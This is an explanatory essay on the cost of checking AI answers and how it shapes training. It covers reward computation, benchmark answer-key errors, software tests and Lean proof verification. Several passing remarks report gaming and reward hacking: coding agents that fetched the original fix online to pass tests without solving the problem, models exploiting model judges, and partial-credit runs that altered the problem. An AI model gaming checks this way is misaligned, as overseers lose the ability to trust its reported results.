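# The cost of checking AI answers and how it should shape rewards, penalties and the decision to attempt a problem

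## What it means to check an answer, and how a check becomes a reward

The cost of checking an AI system's answers is the money, labour and time it takes to find out whether they are right. Developers bear this cost when they train a system by reward, because they must tell right answers from wrong ones to reward the right ones. Users also bear it when they want to know whether they can rely on an answer. The cost ranges from almost nothing to several days of a specialist's work.

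Trivia questions with stored answers are the easiest to check. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presented SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions that each have one indisputable answer. A grader compares the system's reply with the stored answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Checking is more demanding when the system has to prove a theorem in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check mathematics. Lean's kernel, the small trusted program at its core, checks every step of the proof and accepts or rejects it without human help. A research proof in ordinary mathematical prose is the hardest of the three to check, because only a specialist in the field can judge it. The mathematicians of the First Proof project ask AI systems for such proofs, using statements that came up in their own research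 and whose proofs they have not published.

The verifier is whatever decides whether an answer is right: a stored key, a kernel or a referee. Setup cost is spent once, before any answer arrives, and checking cost is spent on each answer. For trivia, nearly all the cost is setup, because somebody has to write the question and make sure the key is correct. For the Lean theorem, somebody has to formalize the statement, and a person should then confirm that it still says what the informal question asked (a statement audit). For the research proof, the checking cost stays high for every answer. First Proof's contributors already had complete solutions to their ten problems, but according to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), each of the 39 submissions in the second batch received at least two referee reports. A correct proof may take a different route from the one on file, so somebody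 has to read it.

A check also has a latency, which is the time it takes to produce a verdict. A lookup takes almost no time. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that the organisers created, tested and graded the First Proof set between March and June 2026.

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or reject a right one (a false rejection). For example, a verifier that compares answers too literally will reject "forty" when the answer key has "40". The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes a remedy, a small language model that compares final answers with reference solutions and ignores differences in format, units and synonyms. Software tests can go wrong in other ways. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes tests that hard-coded a typing error as the expected output, so that a correct program would fail them, and coding agents that fetched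 the original fix from the internet and passed the tests without solving the problem.

The kernel is almost immune to these problems when it checks the proof itself. But the programmer Alperen Keles points out that a perfect prover does not guarantee good theorems, because translating ordinary language into a formal statement may change the meaning. The system can then give a fully rigorous proof of a different statement from the one intended.

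### From verdicts to training

A language model samples its answers from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In reinforcement learning, the developer samples a group of answers to one question and has the verifier score each, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training program then adjusts the model to make answers that scored above the group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. It repeats this with other questions, many thousands of times.

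The method in this form is group-relative training, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier practice relied on a second neural network, about as large as the model itself, to predict what score to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the group's average as the yardstick. The strength of the push on answer i, its advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. An answer therefore has no value except relative to its peers for the same question, and for that reason, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, developers often run GRPO with far more samples per question than other methods.

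Suppose a model gives eight answers and the verifier accepts two, giving each a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which is +1.73 for accepted answers and −0.58 for refused ones. If only one had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a success affects the model more when successes are rarer. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the verdicts the developer paid for.

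Groups in which every answer fails are common on hard questions. If a model is right once in a hundred tries, all eight answers fail in about 92% of groups, and the developer needs roughly a hundred verdicts for each group the model can learn from. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) therefore discarded questions that a weak model solved in at least 15 of 16 tries and questions that a strong model never solved in 16. This filtering saves verdicts later but uses 32 per question.

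The verifier's mistakes enter the same calculation. If only one of the eight answers is right and the verifier also accepts a wrong one, both receive +1.73, so half of the upward push goes to the wrong answer. If the verifier rejects the only right answer, the group provides no training signal. If it rejects one of two right answers, training makes the rejected answer less likely.

To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero purely by reward, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*) sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step for 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million scored answers. This was feasible because programs did the scoring, by matching a final answer against the known result or by running code on test cases. A human referee who needed one hour per answer and worked 2,000 hours a year would take about 2,600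 years. Nobody can train a model on research proofs in this way with human referees checking every answer. Any substitute has to take less time per answer, and will usually be less reliable.

### Verifier's law

This appetite for verdicts lies behind a conjecture of 2025 that Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, calls verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He adds a bolder prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By "easy to verify" he means five properties:

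1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many checks can run at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Graded reward: one can rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2025) quotes, proposed a similar test at about the same time. He says a system can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts efficiently and get a reward for them.

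The law rests on an asymmetry between solving and checking. A Sudoku takes many trials to solve but only a glance to check. A team of engineers took years to write the code behind Instagram, but any layperson can soon tell whether the site works. Wei also names BrowseComp, a set of questions that may require reading hundreds of web pages to answer, though a direct search will often confirm a proposed answer quickly. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) measured the gap for web-search tasks by counting the calls a model made to its tools while searching and while verifying. Verifying took fewer calls than searching on most of the tasks, and the gap was larger on harder ones.

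For other tasks, checking an answer takes about as much effort as producing one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means adding them again, and following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. Sometimes checking is harder. An essay may take less time to write than its claims take to verify, and a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second to propose but would take years to test for benefits in a general population.

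Where a task falls among these cases depends partly on preparation. Wei observes that work done beforehand can make checking easy, such as writing an answer key for a competition problem or a thorough set of test cases for a program. In the terms used here, this raises the setup cost to lower the checking cost. If n answers share one setup cost S, each verdict costs S/n plus the cost of checking that answer. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, so an hour spent on one question's key would add less than a minute to each verdict. Preparation doesn't always cover every answer. For the request "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players helps, but the checker still has to look up any name that isn't on it.

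As evidence for the law, Wei notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the argument, because a sample of almost entirely checkable tasks cannot show that uncheckable ones are harder to learn. Better support comes from particular systems. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) cites AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, two Google DeepMind systems for mathematics, as examples of self-improvement that worked because the verifier was sound.

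Keles offers prime factorisation as a counterexample to the bolder prediction. Multiplying the proposed factors together shows immediately whether they give the number, but a failed attempt doesn't show how wrong it was. He concludes that training needs verifiable progress as well as verifiable answers. Wei's fifth property partly addresses this, and Wei suggests that averaging yes-or-no verdicts over many examples yields a graded reward. But the average doesn't help when every verdict is no, as in the earlier case of the eight failed answers.

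Partial credit can help when few attempts pass the full check. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a model trained to repair the annotations a program verifier needs to prove code correct. At the start, only 3.1% of its held-out attempts verified, and nearly all of the early signal came from credit for the parts of a proof that went through. By the end, 68.8% verified. However, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), which reports a related experiment, warns that with partial credit a rising total may mix real verification with code that merely compiles or attempts that alter the problem.

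The speed of a check matters more for some tasks than for others. Guo and colleagues say long evaluation times kept them from doing much large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering, where their model hardly improved on its predecessor. Yet in the coding runs that *Dockerless* (2026) timed, an agent took 2,308 seconds on average to produce an attempt, and the verifiers took between 41 and 180 seconds to score it, at most 7.2% of the total time. In theorem proving, checking can be the bottleneck. *RLVP* (2026) describes graphics processors sitting almost idle while the proof kernel, which runs on ordinary processors, checked each step. The importance of speed seems to depend on how long a check takes relative to an attempt and on how many checks can run in parallel. The Hunyuan developers built a system that runs over 1,000 programs at once.

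For coding agents, the Qwen Team go further and argue that the asymmetry between producing and checking work is reversing. Models now easily produce large, plausible changes to a program, and establishing that a change does what the user wanted has become the harder job. Tests are easy to run but check only a small part of what the user wanted. Model judges, which are language models used as verifiers, check more of it, but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Expert review captures the user's intention faithfully but cannot scale.

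Even if the law holds, it only describes trainability and doesn't specify how many points a wrong answer should lose or how sure a system should be before it answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a wrong answer and an abstention score the same, even when the verifier is exact and easy to run.

### The check in training and the check in use

Someone who asks a chatbot a trivia question has no answer key. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, calls the key "privileged information", which the developer has during training but nobody has when a new question comes in. He argues that without the key, checking the final answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving the problem, because the answer alone gives little indication of how to reach it. Similarly, coding tasks used in training often come with test cases, while a user may supply only a written description,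 from which someone must still work out what to test.

A user can check a Lean proof by running the same kernel the developer ran, but they must still read and understand the formal statement. A research proof in prose needs a specialist to check it, both for the developer and for the user.

The user can ask another model for a second opinion. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks, measuring how much more often the answers the checker accepted were right than the solver's answers overall. The gain was smallest when models checked their own work and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Strong models were also more likely to accept wrong answers that came from themselves or a closely related model. Even an independent checker can be wrong, since it works without an answer key.

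Otherwise the user has to do the checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) suggests that the first widely adopted AI products clustered around chat, images and short pieces of code because people can judge these in seconds. Longer work takes longer to judge. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on delegating research to AI agents, argues that the tasks most worth delegating are the hardest to verify, because the reader must reconstruct the reasoning behind a result before judging it, whereas someone who had done the work would already know it. The essay offers no measurements to support this, but its argument fits the referee's position in First Proof.

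A developer who sets rewards therefore has two things to consider, the effort of grading an answer during training and the burden on the user who receives one. Grading a trivia answer during training takes almost no effort, but the user must either spend time on a search or skip it and accept whatever harm a wrong answer does.

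## The cost of checking trivia, final answers and code

A verifier with a stored key still has to determine whether an answer agrees with it. The simplest rule is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it has the same characters as the key. This takes almost no computation, but it rejects "W. Weghorst" when the key is "Wout Weghorst".

Normalised match removes differences that shouldn't count, such as capitals, punctuation and spacing, before comparing answers. The developer can also list aliases, other strings to accept. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) gives an example from TriviaQA, an older set of trivia questions. Some of its answers were in capitals, so the experimenters added lower-case versions, but only for answers of more than three letters, presumably because "US" in lower case is another word. Aliases add to the setup work, and nobody can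 list every acceptable phrasing.

A model judge can grade answers phrased in ways that nobody listed in advance. In SimpleQA, the judge compares the answer with the key and should accept it if it contains the whole reference answer and contradicts none of it. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. Naming Wout Weghorst and adding the minutes of his goals is correct, but naming him and adding that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, even if the addition is tentative.

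Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers by hand and disagreed with the judge on two. They also had a trainer answer 1,000 of the questions from scratch. The judge rejected 56 of those answers, 15 of them by mistake. If the 944 accepted answers were all correct, the judge falsely rejected 15 of 959 correct answers, or 1.6%. Another 28 rejections came from faults in the questions, such as reputable sources that disagree on when Nixon left the Naval Reserve. If those 28 answers were defensible, grading with this answer key and judge rejected 43 of 987 good answers, or 4.4%.

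In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had the judge grade each answer ten times and read the answers whose grades varied most, to find where it is least reliable. One cause of the variation was approximate numbers. According to the answer key, the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon classified 200 stars an hour, while one answer gave three a minute, or 180 an hour. SimpleQA's instructions required agreement to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues gave each numerical answer an acceptable range instead, and the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5% to 58.4%. Another cause was hedged answers, which the judge graded inconsistently as attempts or abstentions. This inconsistency matters when wrong answers lose points and abstentions don't.

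Model judges do worse without a reference answer. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites an experiment in which Doddapaneni and colleagues planted errors in answers to make 2,400 test cases. On average, model judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases, and they did better when given a reference answer. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, warn that changing the random seed or the order of the options can shift a judge's scores by as much as the improvements that papers report. They recommend checking answers with a program wherever possible.

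Many developers combine these methods. To train the search agent in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), Tencent checked answers that have one form by exact matching, answers that have several forms with trained models that predict whether two answers are equivalent, and code by running tests.

### Final answers in mathematics

The same mathematical answer can be written in very different ways. Cheng and colleagues told the model to put its final answer in a marked box. A program extracted the answer, and a symbolic algebra program allowed for differences in notation. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EternalMath*, used SymPy, a free algebra package, to compare answers. One of their problems has the answer 2¹⁸⁰ × 180!, and the verifier accepts either that expression or the 384-digit number it equals. FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that the research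 institute Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI, requires the system to submit a short Python function that returns the answer within 30 seconds.

These checks take little effort, but they have limits. An algebra program may not recognise that two complicated expressions are equal, and a numerical tolerance may accept a wrong number that is close to the right one. None of the checks examines the reasoning, so a system can pass by reaching the right answer through a bad argument.

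A bigger problem is that the answer key may be wrong. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, all of which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. Human review raised the total to 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

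Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert questions in over a hundred subjects, has similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 of its physics questions, in which 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole set, confirming 668 questions as released, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some of the faults they found were in the question or the worked solution rather than the answer key. Where the question or the key was wrong, eight models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on average after the revisions. If the revisions had changed only the keys, this would mean that the original keys had marked at least 30% of all answers to those questions wrong when they were right. But the revisions also changed some questions, so part of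 the gain may come from clearer wording.

By comparison, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, an earlier and easier test, contained errors. One reason for the difference may be the way people build hard tests. HLE took only questions that leading models failed, and a model usually "fails" a question whose key is wrong. Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and a model fails all 30 but answers 90% of the others correctly. It also fails 97 sound questions, so 24% of the questions in a test built from its failures have wrong keys. A better model fails fewer sound questions, so the share with wrong keys is higher, at about 61% for a model that answers 98% of the sound questions correctly.

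SimpleQA fits this pattern. Wei and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 3% for the full set. Haas and colleagues favoured questions that three leading models had all got wrong, and they dropped 145 of 1,218 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. The two groups used different criteria, however.

### Code and its tests

For code, a test suite replaces the answer key. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives the system a description of a real problem from an open-source Python project, along with the code from before the repair. Two sets of hidden tests then check the system's change. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterward, to check that the change broke nothing else. The system gets credit only if every test passes.

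The tests usually come from the programmer who made the original repair, and they may check details specific to that repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% the tests were too strict. For example, one problem's tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8% the tests covered features that the description left out. One such description mentions a single bug in a function that finds roots, but the tests cover three bugs.

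OpenAI chose the 138 problems because they were hard. They made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so the audit found faults in about 16% of the whole. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, put the figure at 27.4%, and a review by engineers put it at 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, independently audits the full set and judges 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

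These audits count faulty tasks and don't measure how many right answers the tests reject. The two numbers can differ a lot, because a test that requires the name get_annotation still passes right answers that happen to use it. Faulty tests can also accept wrong answers. In SWE-bench Pro, the engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents named them in 4.1%.

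Models pass many broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the model with that rate must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Weak tests can explain some of these passes, and memory may explain others. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the software release that had introduced it. Training on a test like that would reward a model for having already seen the answer.

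### What a key costs, and what a verdict costs

Most of the money and labour goes into setup. For SimpleQA, one trainer wrote each question, found a web page to support the answer and graded four models' attempts at it. A second trainer then answered it independently, and the question was kept only if their answers agreed. Each of the 4,326 questions therefore took at least two people's work, not counting the work on discarded questions.

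HLE needed specialists. Its organisers offered a prize pool of $500,000, or $200 for each of the 2,500 questions, and Ma and colleagues put the number of contributors at nearly 1,000. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that reviewers with graduate degrees reviewed about 13,000 questions one to three times each. That is between 5 and 16 reviews for every question in the final set. The $200 doesn't include these reviews or later repairs. The prize money rises to about $750 per question if one counts only the 668 that Zhai and colleagues confirmed in their released form.

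Test suites need similar labour even when the tests already exist. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, or about ten reviews for each problem kept. The audit of 138 problems then took at least 828 more reviews.

Ma and colleagues tried to avoid this labour by automating the setup. Their AI agents took theorems from about 400 recent papers and turned them into 891 problem templates, each with a program that computes the answer. One template can yield many questions because the program can generate new numbers. Experts worked through a random sample of 100 problems without seeing the answers and agreed with the program on 98. The method works only for theorems whose results a program can calculate.

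An automatic verdict costs little by comparison. If a model judge reads 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers charge for text) at an assumed price of $1 per million, the verdict costs a tenth of a cent. Checking for an exact match costs less, and running a test suite may take a few minutes of machine time.

The table estimates the cost of a training run, assuming HLE's setup cost of $200 per question and a checking cost of a tenth of a cent per answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million verdicts, in groups of 16 answers to the same question. Spread over 2,500 questions, that would be about 2,130 verdicts per question, so each question would come up about 133 times. Few developers would repeat questions that often, because the model might memorise the answers, so the table also shows costs for fewer verdicts per question.

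| Times the run uses each question | Verdicts per question | Setup cost per verdict | Checking cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | $12.50 | $0.001 |
| 10 | 160 | $1.25 | $0.001 |
| 133 | 2,130 | $0.094 | $0.001 |

Even in the last row, setup costs 94 times as much as checking. If 16% of the keys are wrong, as in the physics sample, the setup cost per verdict based on a correct key rises from 9.4 to 11.2 cents.

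This explains why developers prefer to collect existing questions. Cheng and colleagues had 209,600 of them after removing duplicates and unsuitable items. Writing that many new questions at $200 each would have cost about $42 million. They instead filtered the existing ones with a weak and a strong model, using 32 verdicts per question, or about 6.7 million in total. At a tenth of a cent each, those verdicts come to about $6,700. To help remove questions with wrong answer keys, they also discarded any that the weaker model got right more often than the stronger one, because they found that this often meant the key was wrong and the weaker model had memorised the same mistake.

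Other signs of a bad answer key are also easy to collect. Zhai and colleagues found that errors in questions and keys were strongly associated with how confident the models were. Epoch and OpenAI both used AI to choose which problems to examine more closely. People still had to settle the doubtful cases, and for SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 flagged tasks.

### When there is no key

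Preparing an answer key saves work only if the checker can reuse it for many answers. The question about the Dutch goal against Argentina has one correct answer, which somebody can look up once. Wei's example "name a Dutch soccer player" has thousands, and looking up an unfamiliar name helps again only if another response gives the same name.

Long answers take more searches to check. Wei and colleagues restricted SimpleQA to short answers because a long one may contain dozens of factual claims. A checker has to split the text into separate claims, reword each so that it makes sense alone, find a source and decide whether the source supports it. With 30 claims and an assumed three minutes per claim, this takes an hour and a half, or $30 per answer at $20 an hour. A model can do the same steps for less. If each claim needs five calls at the price assumed above, the calls cost 15 cents per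 answer, plus search fees. Even without those fees, that is 150 times the cost of checking one answer against a key.

Each additional claim also gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. Suppose an automatic checker wrongly rejects 1.6% of true claims, as SimpleQA's judge did, and its errors are independent. An answer made of 30 true claims would then pass every check only about 62% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because SimpleQA's judge had an answer key and this checker has to find its own evidence.

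Human checkers also make mistakes. Of the 1,000 short answers that SimpleQA's third trainer gave, seven were incomplete and six contradicted the source the trainer had cited. Research reports are much harder to check. *DeepFact* (2026), which deals with long reports by AI research agents, argues that even an expert's verdict on a claim can't safely be used as the answer key. The checker has to find and combine evidence from many sources and can easily miss something in a long report. The usual remedy is to have several experts check the same claim and settle their disagreements, but too few people know enough about any one topic to make that practical.

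## The cost of checking a formal proof

A formal proof can be checked without an answer key or a search for evidence, because it contains every step that the verdict depends on. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a specification and a proof as a program that has to meet it. Its kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. Rejecting a wrong proof takes only the computing time needed to reach the step that fails.

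A person or a model usually writes these programs as short commands called tactics, such as an instruction to argue by induction. Lean then expands the tactics into the detailed proof, a step called elaboration. *From Solvers to Research* explains that nobody has to trust the tactics because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

A careful verifier also checks for some loopholes. A writer can leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry", add axioms (statements assumed without proof), or swap the statement for an easier one. The formal companion to *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026) came with checks for all three. One program confirmed that the package had no gaps and that its 4,502 listed claims used only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate check compared 3,653 theorems with statements kept in another file.

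### How long a check takes

For short proofs, loading the library takes longer than checking the proof. *AXLE* (2026), which describes an online service for Lean, reports a test on 5,000 proofs of competition problems. The median proof took less than a second to elaborate, but a fresh copy of Lean first had to load Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. Servers that kept Mathlib in memory handled about twice as many proofs in the same time.

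For longer proofs, elaboration can take most of the time. *Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266,45,0,9)* (2026) proves that a certain network of 266 points cannot exist. Lean took 884 seconds to build the proof from its source, and nanoda, an independent checker, took 24 seconds to check the finished proof. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares proof checkers, timed the official kernel on much larger files, at 11.2 minutes for two proofs about fluid motion that OpenAI published in September 2026 and 33.7 minutes for all of Mathlib.

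A few proofs contain very large calculations. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) finds the fewest multiplications needed to multiply two 3-by-3 matrices in arithmetic with only 0 and 1. The computation used about 478,000 processor-hours, even though compiled programs did the calculations and Lean accepted their results without a kernel check. This shortcut is 100 to 1,000 times faster than the kernel, but it weakens the guarantee. In a test with a small program and an out-of-date compiled library, Lean accepted a proof of a contradiction produced by the same method. Mathlib does not accept proofs that use the shortcut, and in a second version of the matrix proof the kernel does every check.

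The table converts these times into money, assuming one processor at 5 cents an hour.

| Proof | Machine time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median competition proof, with Mathlib loaded | under 1 second | under $0.00002 |
| 266-point network, finished proof | 24 seconds | $0.0003 |
| OpenAI's two proofs about fluids | 11.2 minutes | $0.01 |
| All of Mathlib | 33.7 minutes | $0.03 |
| 3-by-3 matrix multiplication, with the shortcut | 478,000 hours | $23,900 |

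The Lean Kernel Arena also tests whether checkers reject invalid proofs and accept valid ones. The official kernel was right on all 97 invalid proofs and all 150 valid ones. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents another checker, written in Lean itself so that people can prove theorems about how it works. In the arena, it rejected every invalid proof but also seven valid ones, including the file with OpenAI's two proofs. Such a false rejection does little damage, because another checker can settle the matter in minutes.

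Accepting an invalid proof would be worse. The computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan warned in The Indian Express that someone could exploit a bug in the kernel to pass invalid reasoning. Running a second, independent checker reduces this danger, because both checkers would have to accept the bad proof. The second check also takes little time. In the Lean Kernel Arena, the checker nanoda checked all of Mathlib in 16 minutes using four threads.

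### Training a prover on the kernel's verdicts

A prover is a model trained to write formal proofs. It receives a formal statement and proposes tactics, and Lean returns what remains to be proved. The reward is determined by whether the kernel accepts the finished proof.

*From Solvers to Research* describes GPT-f, an early prover that wrote proofs for a system called Metamath. A proof counted only if the Metamath verifier accepted it. The main Metamath library added 23 of GPT-f's proofs, which were shorter than the existing proofs of the same theorems. AlphaProof, which learned from Lean's checks of its proofs, attempted the non-geometry problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AlphaGeometry 2 attempted the geometry. After experts translated the problems into the systems' formal languages, the two systems together scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal.

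Most attempts at a hard theorem fail. If a prover succeeds once in a thousand attempts and each check takes one second, a thousand checks take 17 minutes and cost 1.4 cents. At the same speed, 5.3 million checks, the number used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, would take about 1,470 processor-hours and cost $74. Nobody has to read the failed proofs, so developers can let a prover guess freely and have little reason to penalise it for being wrong.

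The kernel's accuracy matters as much as its cost. If one of 1,000 attempted proofs is valid, only that proof earns a reward when the kernel does the checking. A model judge that accepted only 1% of wrong proofs would also pass about ten of the 999 failures, so about ten of every eleven rewards would go to wrong proofs.

### The cost of translating prose into Lean

The kernel can check only what someone has written in its language, and until recently translating a proof into that language took a great deal of work. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than a greengrocer's stack of oranges, about 74%. After years of review, the referees could not certify the whole proof. Hales (2024) recounts in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* how these delays led to Flyspeck, a large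 collaboration that finished a formal proof in 2014. According to The Indian Express, Hales estimates that the formal proof took about 20 work-years and is around 500,000 lines long.

In 2026 AI systems took over much of the work of formalising proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao said in June that AI was completing nearly all the formalisation tasks in one of his projects within hours (*When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, skilled volunteers had needed weeks for such tasks. In September, Anthropic said its model Claude had formalised an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean.

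The same month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that its agents took about 88 hours to find a proof that the equations can break down. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. OpenAI gave no price for those 17 hours, but its executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

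Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, or about 66 work-years, to formalise the same 166-page paper. He starts from a 2005 rule of thumb that one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours, and assumes that a research page takes 20 times as much work. The factor of 20 is a guess, and without it the total is 6,640 hours. Flyspeck took about 40,000 hours for a proof with hundreds of pages and extensive computer calculations, so Cook's figure may be several times too high. He also compares human working hours with 17 hours of elapsed time, during which many agents may have worked in parallel. The saving is clearly large, but these figures don't give a reliable estimate of its size.

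### A Lean proof that differs from its paper

A model can produce a valid Lean proof without translating the argument it was given. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this by giving GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof incorrectly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a Lean proof that the kernel accepted. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the original argument would have accepted a wrong proof.

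They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean files and found two passages that don't match. One lemma in the paper bounds a solution and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it proves a weaker result. The other passage bounds a term involving the difference in pressure between two solutions. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the solutions' velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The two versions reach their bounds by different arguments.

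Bastounis and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the fact that the model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel doesn't check whether the proof follows the paper. If the paper's argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding another one.

The study does not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and it examines only two passages in detail. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The kernel's check therefore supports the theorem but not the 166 pages of prose, which referees still need to check.

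### What the kernel leaves to people

Even a verified proof supports the theorem only if the formal statement is right. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) separate the questions of whether a verified proof's steps are valid, whether the formal statement means what the informal question asked, and whether the result matters. The kernel checks only the steps. The Navier–Stokes proof illustrates the difference between validity and significance. The mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct, but Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much."

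Kallel and El Louadi measured how much reading the statements require for ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs took up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1, so a person who trusts the kernel can skip more than 99.7% of the material.

But the remaining 0.3% is hard to read. The statement files contain 38 theorem statements and 218 custom definitions used in place of Mathlib's. A reader has to compare each definition with the term's usual meaning. One result about the difficulty of a computing problem comes with 40 definitions, including its own version of NP, a standard class of problems. Another result, a disputed counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes, has a formal statement of only 223 lines. Kallel and El Louadi say the right person could read it in an afternoon, but they think certifying it could take days and would require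 a specialist in the field who also reads Lean fluently. OpenAI's records list the whole set as "agent-reviewed".

OpenAI says it spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten problems, but it didn't say how many others it had tried without success (Willison, 2026). If a specialist spends three days auditing a statement at an assumed $100 an hour, the audit costs $2,400. That is more than OpenAI says it spent on finding the proof, and about 250,000 times the cost of an 11-minute kernel check.

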